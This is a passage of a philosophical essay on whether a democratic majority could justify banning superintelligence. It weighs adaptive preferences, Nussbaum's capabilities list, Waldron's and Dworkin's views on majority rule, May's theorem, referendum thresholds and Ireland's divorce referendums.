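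The minister could say that Elena's lack of ambition is adaptive. She has packed boxes at night for ten years, and perhaps she stopped wanting an interesting career because she saw no way to get one. If so, the remedy is to offer her one, but a ban would mostly keep her in the job that lowered her hopes.

Elena can make the reverse argument. Nearly everyone in history has had to work, so people had good reason to persuade themselves that work was noble. Like the fox who despised the grapes he couldn't reach, they may look down on a life without effort because they couldn't have one. On this view, people rate enfeeblement highly as a reason against AI because they have adapted to a world without superintelligence.

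The obvious way to test whether people reject an option only because they can't have it is to offer it to them. The Swedish lottery results are only a weak test, because many winners still needed their wages. Anthropic found that the 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm listed, and less inclined to slow or stop AI development. Experience may have corrected their fears, or they may have adapted to AI. Nearly two-thirds of them also described themselves as early adopters of technology, so they may never have been very worried.

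Later surveys would not settle the question, because people adapt to whatever happens. After fifty years with either superintelligence or a ban, most people might be glad of whichever they had. Elster discusses a similar difficulty about the Industrial Revolution. People may have become less satisfied as they grew richer, if factories and railways made them want more than they could get. It does not follow that they had been better off when they wanted less.

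Nussbaum points out that adaptation can also be healthy. A child who wants to fly like a bird gives up the idea and is probably happier for it. To tell healthy adaptation from harmful adaptation, she needs a standard other than people's preferences, so she proposes a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, forming one's own conception of the good, play, and taking part in political choices. She hopes that people with different outlooks can accept the list, and she wants governments to secure these capabilities without making people use them.

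Nussbaum's list includes political participation, so if people living with a superintelligence had lost any real chance to influence their government, their contentment would not excuse the loss. But the list does not include difficulty, so a population that happily gave up difficult work would not, by her standard, have adapted to an injustice. The minister can therefore draw some support from her theory on self-rule, but almost none on achievement.

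### What a majority could authorise

If parliament held a referendum and 60% voted for the ban, the minister might say that this ended the argument, because Elena had the same vote as everyone else. Jeremy Waldron defends majority decisions in a similar way in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He argues that people sincerely disagree, even about rights, but need a common policy, and that voting respects them as equals because each person's judgment counts equally. On this view, if a court struck down the ban, a few judges would be imposing their own contested view.

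Dworkin disagrees in *Freedom's Law* (1996). He thinks a majority has moral authority over a citizen only if the community treats her as a full member, which includes letting her make up her own mind about how to live. On his view, 60% of voters can decide where to build a road through Elena's town, but they cannot decide for her that effort matters more than dinner with her children. Rawls's demand for public reasons would still apply. A larger majority would not answer either objection, since both concern what the majority is deciding.

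Waldron's argument is stronger when the state has to choose one policy for everyone, as it does with superintelligence, because the carpenter's loss and the patient's loss both depend on what the whole country does. A vote is a fair way to choose between them if voters are weighing those losses against each other, but much less fair if they are ranking Elena's ideal below the minister's. Voters don't have to give their reasons, so no one could tell from the result alone which they had done.

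The rules of the vote can also favour one side. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, in a choice between two options, only simple majority rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. The Declaration calls for "strong public support" before anyone builds a superintelligence, which presumably means more than 51%. If parliament set the threshold at 60%, 41% of voters could keep the ban in force. A higher threshold might be reasonable because a launch is hard to reverse, but deaths that occur under a ban can't be reversed either.

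A majority for a launch would face a similar limit. It could outvote the carpenter, but it could not take away his political rights or give permanent power to the company that built the machine, because later majorities would then have nothing left to decide. The Future of Life Institute's surveys have the weaknesses of a campaigner's polling. Still, 64% and 69% of respondents favoured a prohibition until superintelligence is safe, so no company can plausibly claim that Americans have agreed to a launch now.

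Public opinion also changes. In 1986, Irish voters kept the country's ban on divorce by a wide margin. In 1995, 50.3% voted to end it, a majority of about 9,000 votes, and in 2019 about 82% voted to make divorce easier. If a majority was enough to justify the ban in 1986, it was also enough to justify ending it in 1995, so no single vote could authorise a ban on superintelligence forever.

A country could guard against acting on a passing mood by voting twice. Sweden normally changes its constitution only if parliament approves the same text two times, with a general election in between. A similar rule for superintelligence would give opponents of a launch several years to change people's minds. It would also delay the first treatments by the same amount of time, and some patients who had voted for the launch both times would die before it happened.
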